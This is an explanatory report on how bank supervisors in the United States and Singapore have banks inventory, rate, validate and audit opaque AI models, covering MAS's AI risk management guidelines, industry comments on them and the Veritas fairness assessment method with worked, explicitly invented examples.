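# How financial supervisors have banks assess AI models, and what this shows about auditing opaque models

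## What financial supervisors do, and what makes a model opaque

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, which payments to stop as suspected fraud and how much capital to hold against losses. A model here is any calculation that turns data into an estimate, from a one-page points table to a neural network. Many newer models come from machine learning, in which a computer fits the calculation to past cases instead of a person writing the formula. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that license and inspect banks and insurers, expect a bank to show that its models work, that they do not unfairly disadvantage groups of customers, and that someone at the bank is responsible for them. US supervisors issued guidance on this in 2011, long before most governments took an interest in AI. Their work bears on the more general problem of how an outsider can check a model without being able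 to follow its workings.

### Supervision and examination

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, distinguish regulation from supervision, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Regulation means writing rules. Supervision means monitoring particular firms to see whether they break those rules or do anything unsafe that no rule mentions, and then making them correct it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, draws much the same distinction in *Tenets of Effective Regulation*. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, a review of the research, point to soft information as a reason to supervise firms rather than rely on better rules alone. For instance, an examiner may notice that the manager who signed off a model cannot say what it does, which would be hard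 to write a rule for.

A supervisor's main tool is the examination, an inspection it carries out whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. Examiners ask for files, interview staff and test samples of the bank's work. In 2009 the US Supreme Court separated this power from the power to sue. New York's attorney general had asked national banks for lending data, under threat of subpoena, to look for discrimination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sued to stop the inquiry. The Court let states sue national banks under state anti-discrimination laws but left administrative subpoenas and other forms of examination to the OCC, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cuomo v. The Clearing House Association, L.L.C* (2011) explains. The state lacked the power to "inspect books and records on demand", in the Court's words as reported in JURIST's *National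 Bank Act does not prevent state enforcement* (2009).

That power matters a good deal for models. A lawsuit requires a plaintiff with grounds to sue, and a complaint requires a customer who has noticed something. If a bank refuses a woman a loan but approves men with the same finances, she can't know this because she sees only her own application, whereas an examiner can ask for all of them.

Supervisors rely heavily on banks' confidential information, and many of their own actions are confidential too, as the New York economists note. Outsiders therefore learn much more about what supervisors expect of models than about what examiners find.

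### Guidance and binding rules

Much of what supervisors have written about models is not legally binding. In Singapore, Acts, regulations and notices have the force of law, but MAS guidelines do not. A firm that departs from the guidelines commits no offence and faces no penalty, according to MAS's classification of its instruments, which the compliance website AML-CFT reproduces. However, how closely a firm follows them may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction*. A bank that expects MAS to inspect it again therefore has a reason to follow them.

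US supervisors have cut this link, at least formally. The Federal Reserve Board (2021) adopted a rule confirming that guidance lacks the force of law and that the Board does not take enforcement action based on it. Under the OCC's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), examiners do not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may criticise a practice that could weaken the bank, harm consumers or lead to a breach of law. Guidance on models could still shape what an examiner considered a weak practice, but the examiner had to name the harm the practice could cause.

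In August 2026 a binding rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, raised the threshold for issuing a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice by which examiners tell a bank to fix something. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue one if the bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law, or if it has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not take to its board. The agencies want material financial risk to take priority over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

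Most of the evidence about a bank's models consists of policies, process and documentation. On a plain reading of the new OCC and FDIC rule, an examiner who finds that nobody independently checked a credit model must link that gap to likely financial damage or a breach of law before demanding a remedy. A profitable model that treats customers badly but breaks no law the examiner can identify would seem not to qualify for a formal notice. The rule took effect on 2 November (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026).

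A 2024 paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, found that only a few financial authorities had issued binding rules specifically for AI in finance (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, *Regulating AI in the financial sector*). Most respondents to an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024 planned no such rules. According to the BIS paper, such rules are rare because existing ones on governance, risk and consumer protection already apply whatever technology a bank uses. The European Union is the large exception, since its AI Act, which covers all industries, classes credit and insurance underwriting as high-risk uses.

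### Three lines of defence

Examiners spend a few weeks at a time at a bank, or keep a resident team at the largest banks, but they cannot check every model. They rely on banks' own checks, which are organised into what the industry calls three lines of defence: the business, risk control and internal audit.

When a bank uses a model to score applications for personal loans, the lending department is the business line. It owns the model, chooses the data, tests the model before use and checks whether borrowers default at about the predicted rate. Because it earns its income from lending, it also has a reason to favor a model that approves loans. Risk control is a team outside the lending department's chain of command. Its specialists carry out validation, a check of the model by people who did not build it, and can demand changes or limit the model's use. Internal audit reports to the board.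 It checks whether the lending department and risk control did the work they were supposed to do, usually without rebuilding the model.

Suppose staff entered monthly income in the data for salaried applicants and annual income for the self-employed. The lending department might catch the error when self-employed borrowers default far more often than predicted. Risk control might catch it sooner, by tracing a sample of entries back to the application forms. If both miss it, internal audit may still discover that risk control signed its approval a week before the sample arrived. That finding would give the board reason to distrust the approval, though it would not reveal the income error.

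The arrangement rests on the assumption that people at each line can understand the model well enough to object to it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), another BIS paper, traces this assumption through the guidance on models. Authorities expect model documents to set out theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and validators to judge whether the design is sound. Under the 2011 US guidance, business staff should also question a model's assumptions when its outputs make no sense. In the paper's view, banks would struggle to meet such provisions with complex AI models, especially models bought from another company.

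### Complexity, secrecy and generality

A model is opaque when the person checking it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity therefore depends partly on who is checking, and a score that a bank does not understand may be clear to the company that sells it. Opacity has three sources, which need different remedies.

Complexity is the most familiar. Consider an old-fashioned scorecard:

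score = 200 + 30 × (owns a home) + 2 × (years in job) − 45 × (missed payments)

A credit scorecard is easy to read because a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount, say 45 points. A decision tree is also easy to read. It sorts applicants by a chain of yes-or-no questions and gives each a number at the end. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees. With 500 trees, each six questions deep, the score is a sum of 500 numbers drawn from as many as 32,000 (500 × 2⁶). The effect of a missed payment now depends on the answers to other questions, so there is no single figure to look up. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, each mixing many inputs, so even its individual parts are not readable. Bank supervisors worried about this well before the current wave of AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a 2001 warning from the Basel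 Committee, which sets international banking standards, that a "black box" that a bank's staff do not understand gives no confidence in its estimates.

Secrecy can also make a model opaque. A software company may sell the bank a credit score and keep the formula as a trade secret. Even if the formula were as simple as the scorecard above, the bank would see only the score. Methods for explaining complex models do little to solve this problem. A contract requiring the vendor to open its files would help more, as would a supervisor with legal power over the vendor.

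Generality became a prominent concern with large language models, which produce text in response to text. A credit model has one job, and a single table comparing predicted with actual defaults largely shows how well it does that job. No single table can do this for a language model, because a bank may use the same model to summarise loan files, draft letters to customers and answer staff questions about policy. A low error rate at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Even a checker with all the code would not know how well the model performs a task that nobody has tried. A bank that rents a language model from an outside company faces complexity, secrecy and generality together.

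### What a checker needs to see

An audit needs a claim, evidence for the claim, and someone able to test that evidence. "Our model is responsible" can't be audited, because no evidence could count against it. A precise claim isn't enough either if nobody outside the lending department can test the report supporting it, because everyone else then has to take the department's word.

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on which of four kinds of access they have. Document access means reading reports about the model. Record access means having the model's past inputs and the outcomes that followed. Query access means running one's own inputs through the model. Internal access means inspecting its weights (the numbers the computer fitted), code and training data.

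Suppose a bank claims that its credit model treats men and women alike, meaning that their approval rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The bank could have chosen another definition, such as equal error rates, and the choice matters a great deal. The figures that follow are invented.

With document access, the checker reads a fairness report giving approval rates of 61% for men and 59% for women. She can check whether the bank defined its terms and whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. She also learns from a footnote that the comparison covers only applicants in full-time work, which is useful to know. But she still cannot tell whether the approval rates are right.

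With record access, she has the files on all 20,000 applicants, half of them women, and counts the approvals herself. The bank approved 6,000 men and 5,000 women, a gap of ten percentage points, so the claim is false as stated. Complete records that include each applicant's sex are enough to establish this, without seeing inside the model. She cannot learn how many of the women the bank refused would have repaid, because nobody lent them the money.

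Query access lets her look for the cause. She resubmits 1,000 applications with only the applicant's sex changed, and no score changes, so the model does not use sex directly, at least for these applicants. Then she changes full-time work to part-time, and scores drop by 40 points. If more of the women than the men work part-time, that explains some of the gap. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces a worse result for that group. Queries alone would have revealed the 40-point drop but not the ten-point gap among real applicants. She also has to trust that the bank uses the same version of the model she is querying.

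Internal access can settle that last doubt. It also lets her investigate why the model gives part-time work so much weight. Perhaps the training data contained few part-time workers, most of them from one town where a factory had closed. She can refit the model without part-time work as an input and measure how much accuracy it loses. But the weights don't list who applied or what happened to them, so she still needs records. And if the model is a neural network with billions of weights, its complexity still makes it opaque, even though it is no longer secret from her.

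### The FEAT principles and the documents around them

In 2018 MAS issued principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for Singapore's financial firms. The principles are voluntary and cover decisions that firms make with AI or data analytics.

On fairness, a firm should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless it can justify the decisions, and it should be able to justify any use of personal attributes as inputs. It should also regularly review its data and models for accuracy and unintended bias, and check that the models behave as intended. On ethics, the firm should follow its own ethical standards and hold AI decisions to at least the standard it sets for human ones. On accountability, someone with proper authority should approve the use of AI, management and the board should know about it, and the firm should take responsibility for models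 it bought as well as those it built. Customers should be able to enquire, appeal and ask for a review, and the review should consider relevant, verified information they supply. On transparency, the firm should tell customers that it uses AI and, on request, explain what data it used, how the data affected the decision and how the decision may affect them.

Some of these principles are easier to audit than others. An auditor with access to records can test whether a group does worse, though the phrase "unless it can justify" leaves room for a long argument about whether the difference is justified. It is much harder to test whether a firm has met its own ethical standards, and the auditor may have little evidence beyond documents. Veritas, a project that MAS ran with industry, later turned the principles into assessment methods.

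FEAT was an early attempt to address AI directly. Even guidance on models in general was scarce; Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed documents from just five countries. Those documents appear below, along with two others that supervisors and banks discuss and the main steps in Singapore, which are described in Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

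- April 2011, United States: the Federal Reserve and the OCC issue guidance on model risk management (non-binding).
- 2018, Singapore: MAS issues the FEAT principles (voluntary).
- August 2021, United States: the OCC publishes a handbook on model risk that takes in AI (a manual for examiners).
- November 2021, Japan: the Financial Services Agency issues principles for model risk management (guidance).
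- November 2022, United Arab Emirates: the central bank issues model management standards (requirements for banks).
- May 2023, United Kingdom: the Prudential Regulation Authority issues model risk principles for banks (supervisory expectations).
- November 2023, Canada: the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions publishes a draft guideline on model risk (proposed).
- November 2023, Singapore: Project MindForge, an industry initiative that MAS launched, produces a risk framework for generative AI (voluntary).
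- 2025, international: the International Association of Insurance Supervisors explains how its existing principles apply to AI (guidance for supervisors).
- November 2025, Singapore: MAS opens a consultation on AI risk management guidelines (proposed).
- March 2026, Singapore: MAS publishes a toolkit that a consortium of 24 firms helped to develop (voluntary).
- August 2026, United States: the OCC and the FDIC restrict when examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (binding).
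- October 2026, Singapore: MAS issues the final guidelines (non-binding), which Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports will apply in stages from October 2027 to October 2028.

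## Listing AI uses, ranking their risk and naming who is responsible

Supervisors want banks to start by finding and listing the AI they use, because a bank can't control a model it doesn't know it has. The bank then rates how much harm each use could do, sets controls to match, and names the people responsible. Validators and examiners pick what to test from the list, so a use missing from it will probably go untested.

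MAS expects these steps under the non-binding guidelines it issued on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI, which produces text or images, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) based *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) on its mid-2024 review of how selected banks managed AI. MAS wanted good practices to share with the industry, so the paper is much better evidence of what well-organised banks do than of how many banks fall short. On oversight and inventories, the paper refers to "most banks" or "some banks" without giving numbers, and some of the findings are what banks told MAS about themselves.

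### Finding the AI

Many governments use the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. MAS found that even a widely accepted definition like this one leaves considerable ambiguity. The scorecard that deducts 45 points for each missed payment is an example. Few people would call it AI if a loan officer picked the number 45 from experience, but some would if a computer fitted the number to past loans, even though the formula and its mistakes would be the same.

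Most of the banks in the review extended the definition of a model in their existing policies to cover AI. Some told MAS that they looked for uncertainty in the output, which AI shares with conventional models. A model that predicts default can be wrong about a borrower even when its code works as intended, whereas a currency converter, which multiplies by a known rate, gives a wrong answer only if something has broken. The uncertainty test covers the scorecard regardless of who picked the 45, which seems right if the purpose is to control risk rather than to settle what counts as AI.

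The team that manages model risk typically applies the definition, and may make the final decision on whether a tool counts as AI. It may also set up attestations in which, for example, department heads sign a statement of the AI their staff use. Some banks have built portals where staff register and classify tools.

An attestation is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge. Suppose the company that supplies the bank's document software adds a "summarise" button in a routine update. The head of lending may attest in good faith that her department uses no generative AI, even though half her staff press the button every day. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms active in Asian markets, asked MAS whether it expected attestations, automated discovery tools or some mixture. An examiner could check the bank's list against its software purchases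 and its network traffic to AI suppliers. A tool that appears in the traffic but not on the list proves the list is incomplete. Finding no such tool is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since staff may be using their own phones.

MAS's November 2025 draft seemed to require only basic policies on AI use from firms that did not use AI as an integrated part of their business processes. It did not count summarising research papers as integrated use. ASIFMA found the boundary unclear and proposed that a tool able to generate content for clients should count as integrated. That is sensible, because an analyst can summarise a paper for her own use and later paste the summary into a client's report.

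### Recording each use

Most banks in the 2024 review kept a formal AI inventory, a central record of where they use AI. According to MAS, one of its main purposes is to help keep each model within the scope the bank approved, including the purpose, the jurisdiction and the system it runs in. For example, banks use machine learning to estimate how many borrowers will repay loans early. Suppose a bank approved such a model for home loans in Singapore, and a team in another country started using it unchanged for car loans. The model's test results would still be accurate for home loans, but they would not show how well it works for car loans. A record of the approved scope would give others at the bank a reason to object.

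In the draft, MAS proposed that firms keep an accurate and up-to-date inventory of all their AI usage. ASIFMA warned of an "immense operational burden" if firms had to record every attribute of every use, model, system and third-party feature, and said the cost could deter firms from adopting AI at all. It proposed a full record for higher-risk uses and a minimal one for the rest. It also wanted to let firms keep a single global or regional inventory, and asked whether a use is relevant to Singapore because the client's account is there, because the employee works there, or merely because Singapore staff can open the global platform.

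ASIFMA's letter also complained that the draft treated "model", "system" and "use case" as interchangeable. This problem is separate from the cost of the inventories, which ASIFMA's members could be expected to stress because they would pay it. A system is the software around a model, and it may contain several models. A use case is the job that the bank gives the system. A scorecard that decides personal loans usually takes up one line in the inventory whichever term the bank follows, so confusing the terms does little damage. A language model that does many jobs could take up one line or a hundred, depending on the term.

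An inventory is weak evidence by itself. A checker with document access can see whether each entry has an owner, a purpose and an approval date, but she needs records of actual use to find out whether the entries are true.

### Rating materiality

Materiality is how much harm a model could do in a given use. The banks MAS reviewed rated materiality on dimensions such as the AI's impact on the bank and other people, its complexity, and how much the bank relies on it. MAS proposed these three dimensions in its 2025 draft.

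Most ASIFMA members thought complexity should not be a main dimension. They argued that a simple model can seriously harm clients, while a complex internal tool may do very little harm. They added that if all agents count as complex, the label no longer helps distinguish between them.

An invented scoring scheme illustrates the objection. A bank gives each use one to three points each for impact, complexity and reliance, then adds them up. A simple scorecard that automatically approves or refuses personal loans gets three for impact, one for complexity and three for reliance, for a total of seven. A neural network that decides how much cash to load into ATMs also totals seven, with one for impact, three for complexity and three for reliance. Yet an error in the scorecard could make the bank refuse loans to thousands of people who would have repaid them, while an error in the network would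 leave some ATMs empty over a weekend. If the bank instead multiplies impact by reliance and leaves out complexity, the scorecard gets nine and the network gets three.

Complexity still matters for deciding how much checking a use needs. A validator can find a penalty for part-time work by reading a scorecard, but she has to test a neural network on samples, and it may fail on a kind of case they don't include. If two uses could do equal harm, the one with the more opaque model needs more testing. ASIFMA came close to this view, accepting a model's characteristics as a secondary factor that could modify a rating.

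Reliance is hard to rate because it can change while the model stays the same. When a bank introduces a tool that drafts credit assessments, its officers may check every line, but a year later they may sign the drafts without checking them. The inventory will still show that a person reviews each assessment. The bank could measure how often officers change a draft, but if they change only one in a hundred, either the drafts are very good or nobody is reading them. Planting errors in a few test drafts would show whether officers are reading them.

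The department that wants to use a model has a reason to rate its risk low, since a low rating means fewer checks and an earlier launch. Risk control therefore needs to review the rating too. An examiner can look for low-rated uses that affect many customers, using only the inventory and some records of volume.

### Controls and the two deadlines

A rating is useful only if it changes what the bank does. The draft contained controls for the whole life of a model, from choosing data and an algorithm to testing, independent validation, monitoring and switching it off. ASIFMA complained that MAS had accepted the principle of proportionality but had not applied it consistently to each control. It thought firms should not have to document their choice of model for low-risk uses, and that some small pilots should be able to move into full use before testing was complete.

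A bank rates the risk of an AI use before it has much evidence, so a low rating is partly a guess that testing is supposed to confirm. If a low rating also lets the bank run a pilot without finishing the tests, a wrong guess may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Small pilots are safer when they have a fixed end date or when a person checks every output.

ASIFMA had a stronger argument about reproducibility, which means that someone who repeats the work gets the same result. It called this unrealistic even for established machine learning, and harder still for models that keep updating. It suggested that auditors check the process and method instead. However, a well-documented process can produce bad results, so auditors would still need to examine a sample of outputs.

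The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, objected to the whole exercise, arguing that existing rules were enough. It said fund managers must already give investors accurate information and keep their systems secure, with or without AI, and that detailed rules for AI alone could discourage them from adopting useful tools. It urged MAS to work with industry on voluntary resources instead, and to wait for the results of international discussions among securities regulators.

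This argument is strong where the harm is visible. If a fund sends investors a false figure, it has broken the rule whether a person or a model produced the figure. The argument is weaker for harm that nobody notices, such as when a model wrongly refuses some applicants. Requiring an inventory makes a firm find out which of its models affect customers, which a duty to treat them properly doesn't do by itself.

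MAS went ahead with the guidelines. According to Tan, it said respondents had expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. That fits the two letters, which both asked for proportionality, though the Investment Company Institute asked for it only as a fallback if MAS insisted on issuing guidelines. The final guidelines still apply to all institutions and all AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that they also make firms accountable for AI that other companies build or run. ASIFMA had wanted more guidance on agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about what would be useful.

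The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months. ASIFMA's members could accept that if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but they also asked it to consider phasing in the harder parts, among which they counted the inventory, life-cycle controls and third-party governance. MAS settled on two dates:

| Date | Sections of the guidelines | Subject |
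|---|---|---|
| From 7 October 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight and risk management systems |
| By 7 October 2028 | 5 and 6 | Life-cycle controls and capabilities |

The draft grouped identification, inventories and materiality ratings with the risk management systems. If the final text keeps that grouping, banks get no extra time for the inventory but an extra year for most of the controls that depend on it. This order is logical, since a bank has to know which AI it uses before it can decide what to test. But in early 2028 an examiner could find that a bank has a complete inventory and has not validated a use with the highest rating, yet has not departed from the new guidelines. MAS's older expectations on matters such as technology risk and outsourcing would still apply.

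### Who answers for a model

According to Tan's account of the final guidelines, the board and senior management should oversee AI risk with clear lines of accountability and set the firm's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. For AI, this could be a rule that no model may refuse a mortgage unless an employee has looked at the application.

ASIFMA thought the draft gave boards too many detailed duties. It wanted the board to set the tone, the strategy and the risk appetite, and to leave daily oversight to committees and senior managers. A board that meets every few weeks can't usefully discuss hundreds of models, so it has to delegate some of this work. But the board needs to learn when managers exceed the limits it set. The bank can easily monitor a mortgage rule like the one above by counting the exceptions, which it can't do with a statement such as "We use AI responsibly".

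MAS also proposed that firms whose overall AI risk is material should set up a dedicated committee drawn from different departments. The 2024 review had found that a number of banks already had such forums, typically with members from data, risk, legal, compliance, technology and audit. ASIFMA's members objected to having to create a new committee when an existing risk committee could do the work. That objection seems reasonable. A bigger danger, with either arrangement, is that the committee approves a model while each department assumes another one checked it.

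More promisingly, some banks in the review linked each general principle to specific controls, and each control to the department responsible for it. For example, a bank whose principle is to treat applicants fairly might have its retail credit risk department compare approval rates every quarter. The principle alone is almost impossible to audit, but an auditor can ask the department for last quarter's comparison. If it doesn't exist, she knows which control failed and which department was responsible. The Veritas project pursued a similar aim for the FEAT principles with its toolkit and case studies.

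Large international groups must also settle where the responsible person should be based. ASIFMA asked MAS to accept a senior risk officer appointed for the region instead of one employed in Singapore, and the Investment Company Institute asked that global fund managers be free to rely on group staff and policies. Many groups build their AI centrally, so the people who understand a model best may well be in New York or London, but they may know little about how the Singapore office uses it. A group officer could be responsible for the model and a local manager for its use, provided that both know how the responsibilities are divided.

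Other supervisors had asked for accountability years earlier. In 2019 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued guiding principles on big data and AI that covered governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and data privacy. The Dutch central bank's principles, published the same year, also included accountability, along with the skills of staff. Described this generally, both sets differ little from Singapore's FEAT principles. ASIFMA still cited Hong Kong as an example for MAS to follow, because in its view supervisors there assess the overall risk of an application rather than sorting AI into fixed categories.

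### One language model with forty uses

In 2024, MAS found that banks were at an early stage with generative AI, mostly testing it as an aid to staff rather than in direct contact with customers. But a single language model could serve many departments, which makes it hard to record in an inventory designed for models with one use each.

Consider an invented bank that rents one language model and uses it for forty tasks. It rates four of them high, eleven medium and twenty-five low. Five of the forty look like this:

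| Use | What an error could do | Who checks the output | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising loan files | Hide a missed payment, or invent one | A credit officer, who may not reopen the file | High |
| Answering customers' questions online | Give a customer the wrong fee or deadline | Nobody, before the customer reads it | High |
| Drafting replies to complaints | Misstate a customer's rights | A complaints handler | Medium |
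| Searching staff policies | Send an employee to an outdated rule | The employee | Medium |
| Writing up internal meetings | Record a decision wrongly | Those who attended | Low |

A bank that lists the model only once has to give all its uses the same risk rating. If the bank rates the model low because it was first used for meeting notes, nobody compares the loan summaries with the loan files. If it rates the model by its most dangerous use, the meeting notes need the same validation as the loan summaries, and staff will be tempted to take notes with an unlisted tool. The entry also needs one owner, probably someone in the technology department, who can tell whether the model is running but not whether a summary has left out something a credit officer needed. If the approved purpose is "text tasks", it will cover almost everything staff do with the model.

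Listing every use solves these problems but takes time. At a hypothetical bank, a full record takes 12 hours to prepare, a medium one 4 hours and a short one 1 hour. The supplier changes the model four times a year. After each change, the bank spends 10 hours retesting each high-rated use and 2 hours retesting each medium-rated one, and does not retest low-rated uses.

| Approach | Records | Retesting in a year | Total |
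|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for the model | 12 hours | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| Forty entries, all treated as high | 480 hours | 1,600 hours | 2,080 hours |
| Forty entries, treated by rating | 117 hours | 248 hours | 365 hours |

One employee would need a full year of 40-hour weeks to treat every use as high-risk, but only about nine weeks to treat each according to its rating. On these figures, ASIFMA is right that a uniform record for every use would be wasteful. But most of the time goes into retesting, and the short records for all twenty-five low-rated uses take only 25 hours in total. Leaving those uses off the list to save that time would be a mistake, because the bank only knows they are low-risk after someone has looked at them.

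All forty uses run on the same model, so the model's own complexity adds the same number of points to each. Their ranking therefore depends mainly on impact and reliance, but the added points may push all forty over the threshold for strict controls.

The bank still needs an entry for the model itself, linked to all forty uses, so that someone can look up what will be affected when the supplier announces a new version. The model may also carry a risk that none of the uses shows separately. The bank could manage for a day without meeting notes, or without policy search, but losing all forty tasks at once, including the customer chat, would be much more serious. ASIFMA's principle that risk comes from the use and not the model is a good guide to rating individual uses, but it doesn't cover this kind of shared failure.

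The same link matters for switching the model off. ASIFMA asked when MAS would expect a "kill switch" that disables a system immediately, and when a narrower control would do, such as disabling one function or sending requests elsewhere. With a single switch, a manager who discovers bad loan summaries must either leave them running or stop thirty-nine other tasks as well, so she is likely to hesitate. If the bank can stop each use separately, it can give each owner the power to stop her own, so that the person listed as responsible can act when something goes wrong.

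Agents make AI uses harder to count. ASIFMA asked whether a firm must list several agents separately if they run on one system, and warned that the inventory could become unmanageable. For example, one agent might read an applicant's payslips, another work out what she can afford and a third draft the offer. If the first mistakes annual pay for monthly pay, the others may work perfectly and the applicant still gets an offer twelve times too large. If each agent had a separate entry with good test results, the firm could miss this error. With one entry for the whole chain, naming each agent, the tester would have to check the final offer. An agent that also works in another chain would need to be listed there too.

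Inventories therefore work for general-purpose models if banks list each use and link it to the underlying model. Naming a responsible person works less well. A credit manager can decide whether to use the model for loan files, who reads the summaries and when to stop using it, but she can't explain why it left a missed payment out of a summary, and she had no say in how the supplier trained it. It is fair to hold her responsible for testing the summaries, but her name in the inventory doesn't show that anyone understands the model.

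New uses are also much easier to create with a language model. A new scorecard takes data, developers and months of work, so the bank has many chances to notice it, whereas an employee can create a new use of a language model just by typing a new instruction. The bank can require every request to pass through a gateway that accepts only registered uses. This would catch a department that never registered, but not an employee who pastes a loan file into the meeting-notes tool. To detect that, someone has to read a sample of what staff send to the model and compare it with the inventory.

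## Measuring fairness: Singapore's Veritas method

An examiner can learn from an inventory that a bank uses a model to approve personal loans, rates that use as high-risk and holds the head of lending responsible for it, but not whether the model is fair. The FEAT principles don't settle this either, because they don't specify how to measure a disadvantage or what would justify it. Singapore announced the Veritas project in 2019 to turn the principles into a procedure that a bank could follow and someone else could check.

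MAS convened a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms, which began with fairness. Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics* names the two teams that did most of the early work. The Singapore bank UOB and Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research group, worked on customer marketing. MAS's chief fintech officer promised "a mathematical way to validate" AI against the principles, according to KrASIA's *Singapore's MAS is developing fairness metrics for responsible AI adoptions*. The consortium published its method in January 2021, and it is mostly a list of questions, with some mathematics.

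### Eighteen questions in five parts

*Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) is an account of the method by Gradient Institute, which helped design it. The people who design, build and run a system answer 18 questions about it. An independent assessor then uses their answers to judge how well the system fits the fairness principles.

The designers leave the definition of fairness to each system's owners. They ask the owners to "stake a claim" by saying what fairness should mean for the system and how to measure it, preferably before they build it. The owners then supply evidence that the system does what they claimed. An expert can judge that evidence without deciding whether the owners picked the right kind of fairness. McCalman hopes that banks will show parts of the assessment to customers, ethics panels, regulators and the public, so that these groups can argue about the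 choice.

The questions fall into five parts, labelled A to E in Li's MAS presentation, *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*. Li also lists three roles: the system's developer, its deployer and its assessor. For a personal loan model, the developer is the data science team and the deployer is the lending department.

Part A describes the system's objectives and context, including whom the model affects and how it could help or harm them, so the lending department is best placed to write it. For example, applicants who can afford a loan benefit from getting one and lose out if the bank refuses, while those who can't afford it may be worse off if the bank approves it. The system's owners are supposed to derive their fairness measure from these benefits and harms rather than pick one from a textbook.

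In Part B, the owners check the data and the model for unintended bias, a task mainly for the developer. *Responsible AI trade-offs in Insurance* (Baldassarre, 2023) gives the example of a car-loan data set with too few women, which the developer can correct by giving the women's records more weight. A fraud model may also do badly because it groups new customers with long-standing ones, and two separate models may then work better.

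In Part C, the owners calculate the chosen measure for each group they consider at risk of disadvantage. In Part D, they must justify any use of personal attributes such as age or nationality. According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, they can do this by training the model with and without the attribute and comparing the results. If removing age barely reduces the model's accuracy, the bank will struggle to justify using age. Part E covers how the bank monitors the system after launch, when applicants may no longer resemble those in the training data.

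The procedure produces a series of documents. In Li's outline, the bank first sets the scope and adapts the questions, then records which measures it chose and why. It then produces a self-assessment report, with feedback from people inside the bank, and finally reports externally. The term "self-assessment" suggests that the assessor has to be independent of the model's owners but not of the bank.

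In 2022 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the consultancy Accenture revised the method. Baldassarre, a data scientist at Swiss Re, describes 13 questions specific to fairness and four general ones, spread over the stages of building a system. The questions on personal attributes now come before the measurement of disadvantage. This order seems better, because dropping an attribute takes much less work before the model exists. For a low-risk system, a firm may answer only some of the questions.

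### Three measures of the same loans

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and three of them come up constantly in lending. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay:

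P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and also the matching condition for people who would not repay:

P(approved | would not repay, group A) = P(approved | would not repay, group B)

Consider an invented bank with 1,000 applicants in each group. The bank counts a ratio below 0.80 as a failure.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
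|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 | |
| Approved | 700 | 525 | |
| Approved and would repay | 640 | 450 | |
| Approval rate, everyone | 70% | 52.5% | 0.75 |
| Approval rate, those who would repay | 80% | 75% | 0.94 |
| Approval rate, those who would not repay | 30% | 18.75% | 0.63 |

The model fails on demographic parity and passes on equal opportunity. It fails on equalised odds, because applicants who would default are more likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. This may not favour group A, since a loan that someone can't repay may harm them more than a refusal.

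The bank can't fix this by satisfying all three definitions at once. Suppose it approves a share *t* of those who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not, and uses the same *t* and *f* for both groups, as equalised odds requires. The overall approval rates are then:

group A: 0.8*t* + 0.2*f*

group B: 0.6*t* + 0.4*f*

The difference is 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only when *t* equals *f* and the model is no better than chance at predicting who will repay. As long as the groups repay at different rates, a useful model can't meet both demographic parity and equalised odds.

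The same formulas help explain the gap. If the bank treated group B exactly as it treats group A, with *t* at 80% and *f* at 30%, it would approve 60% of group B. So 10 of the gap's 17.5 percentage points come from the groups' different repayment rates, and the other 7.5 come from the bank treating similar applicants differently. The 10 points may still reflect an injustice, for instance if employers pay group B less for the same work, but changing the model would not remove that injustice.

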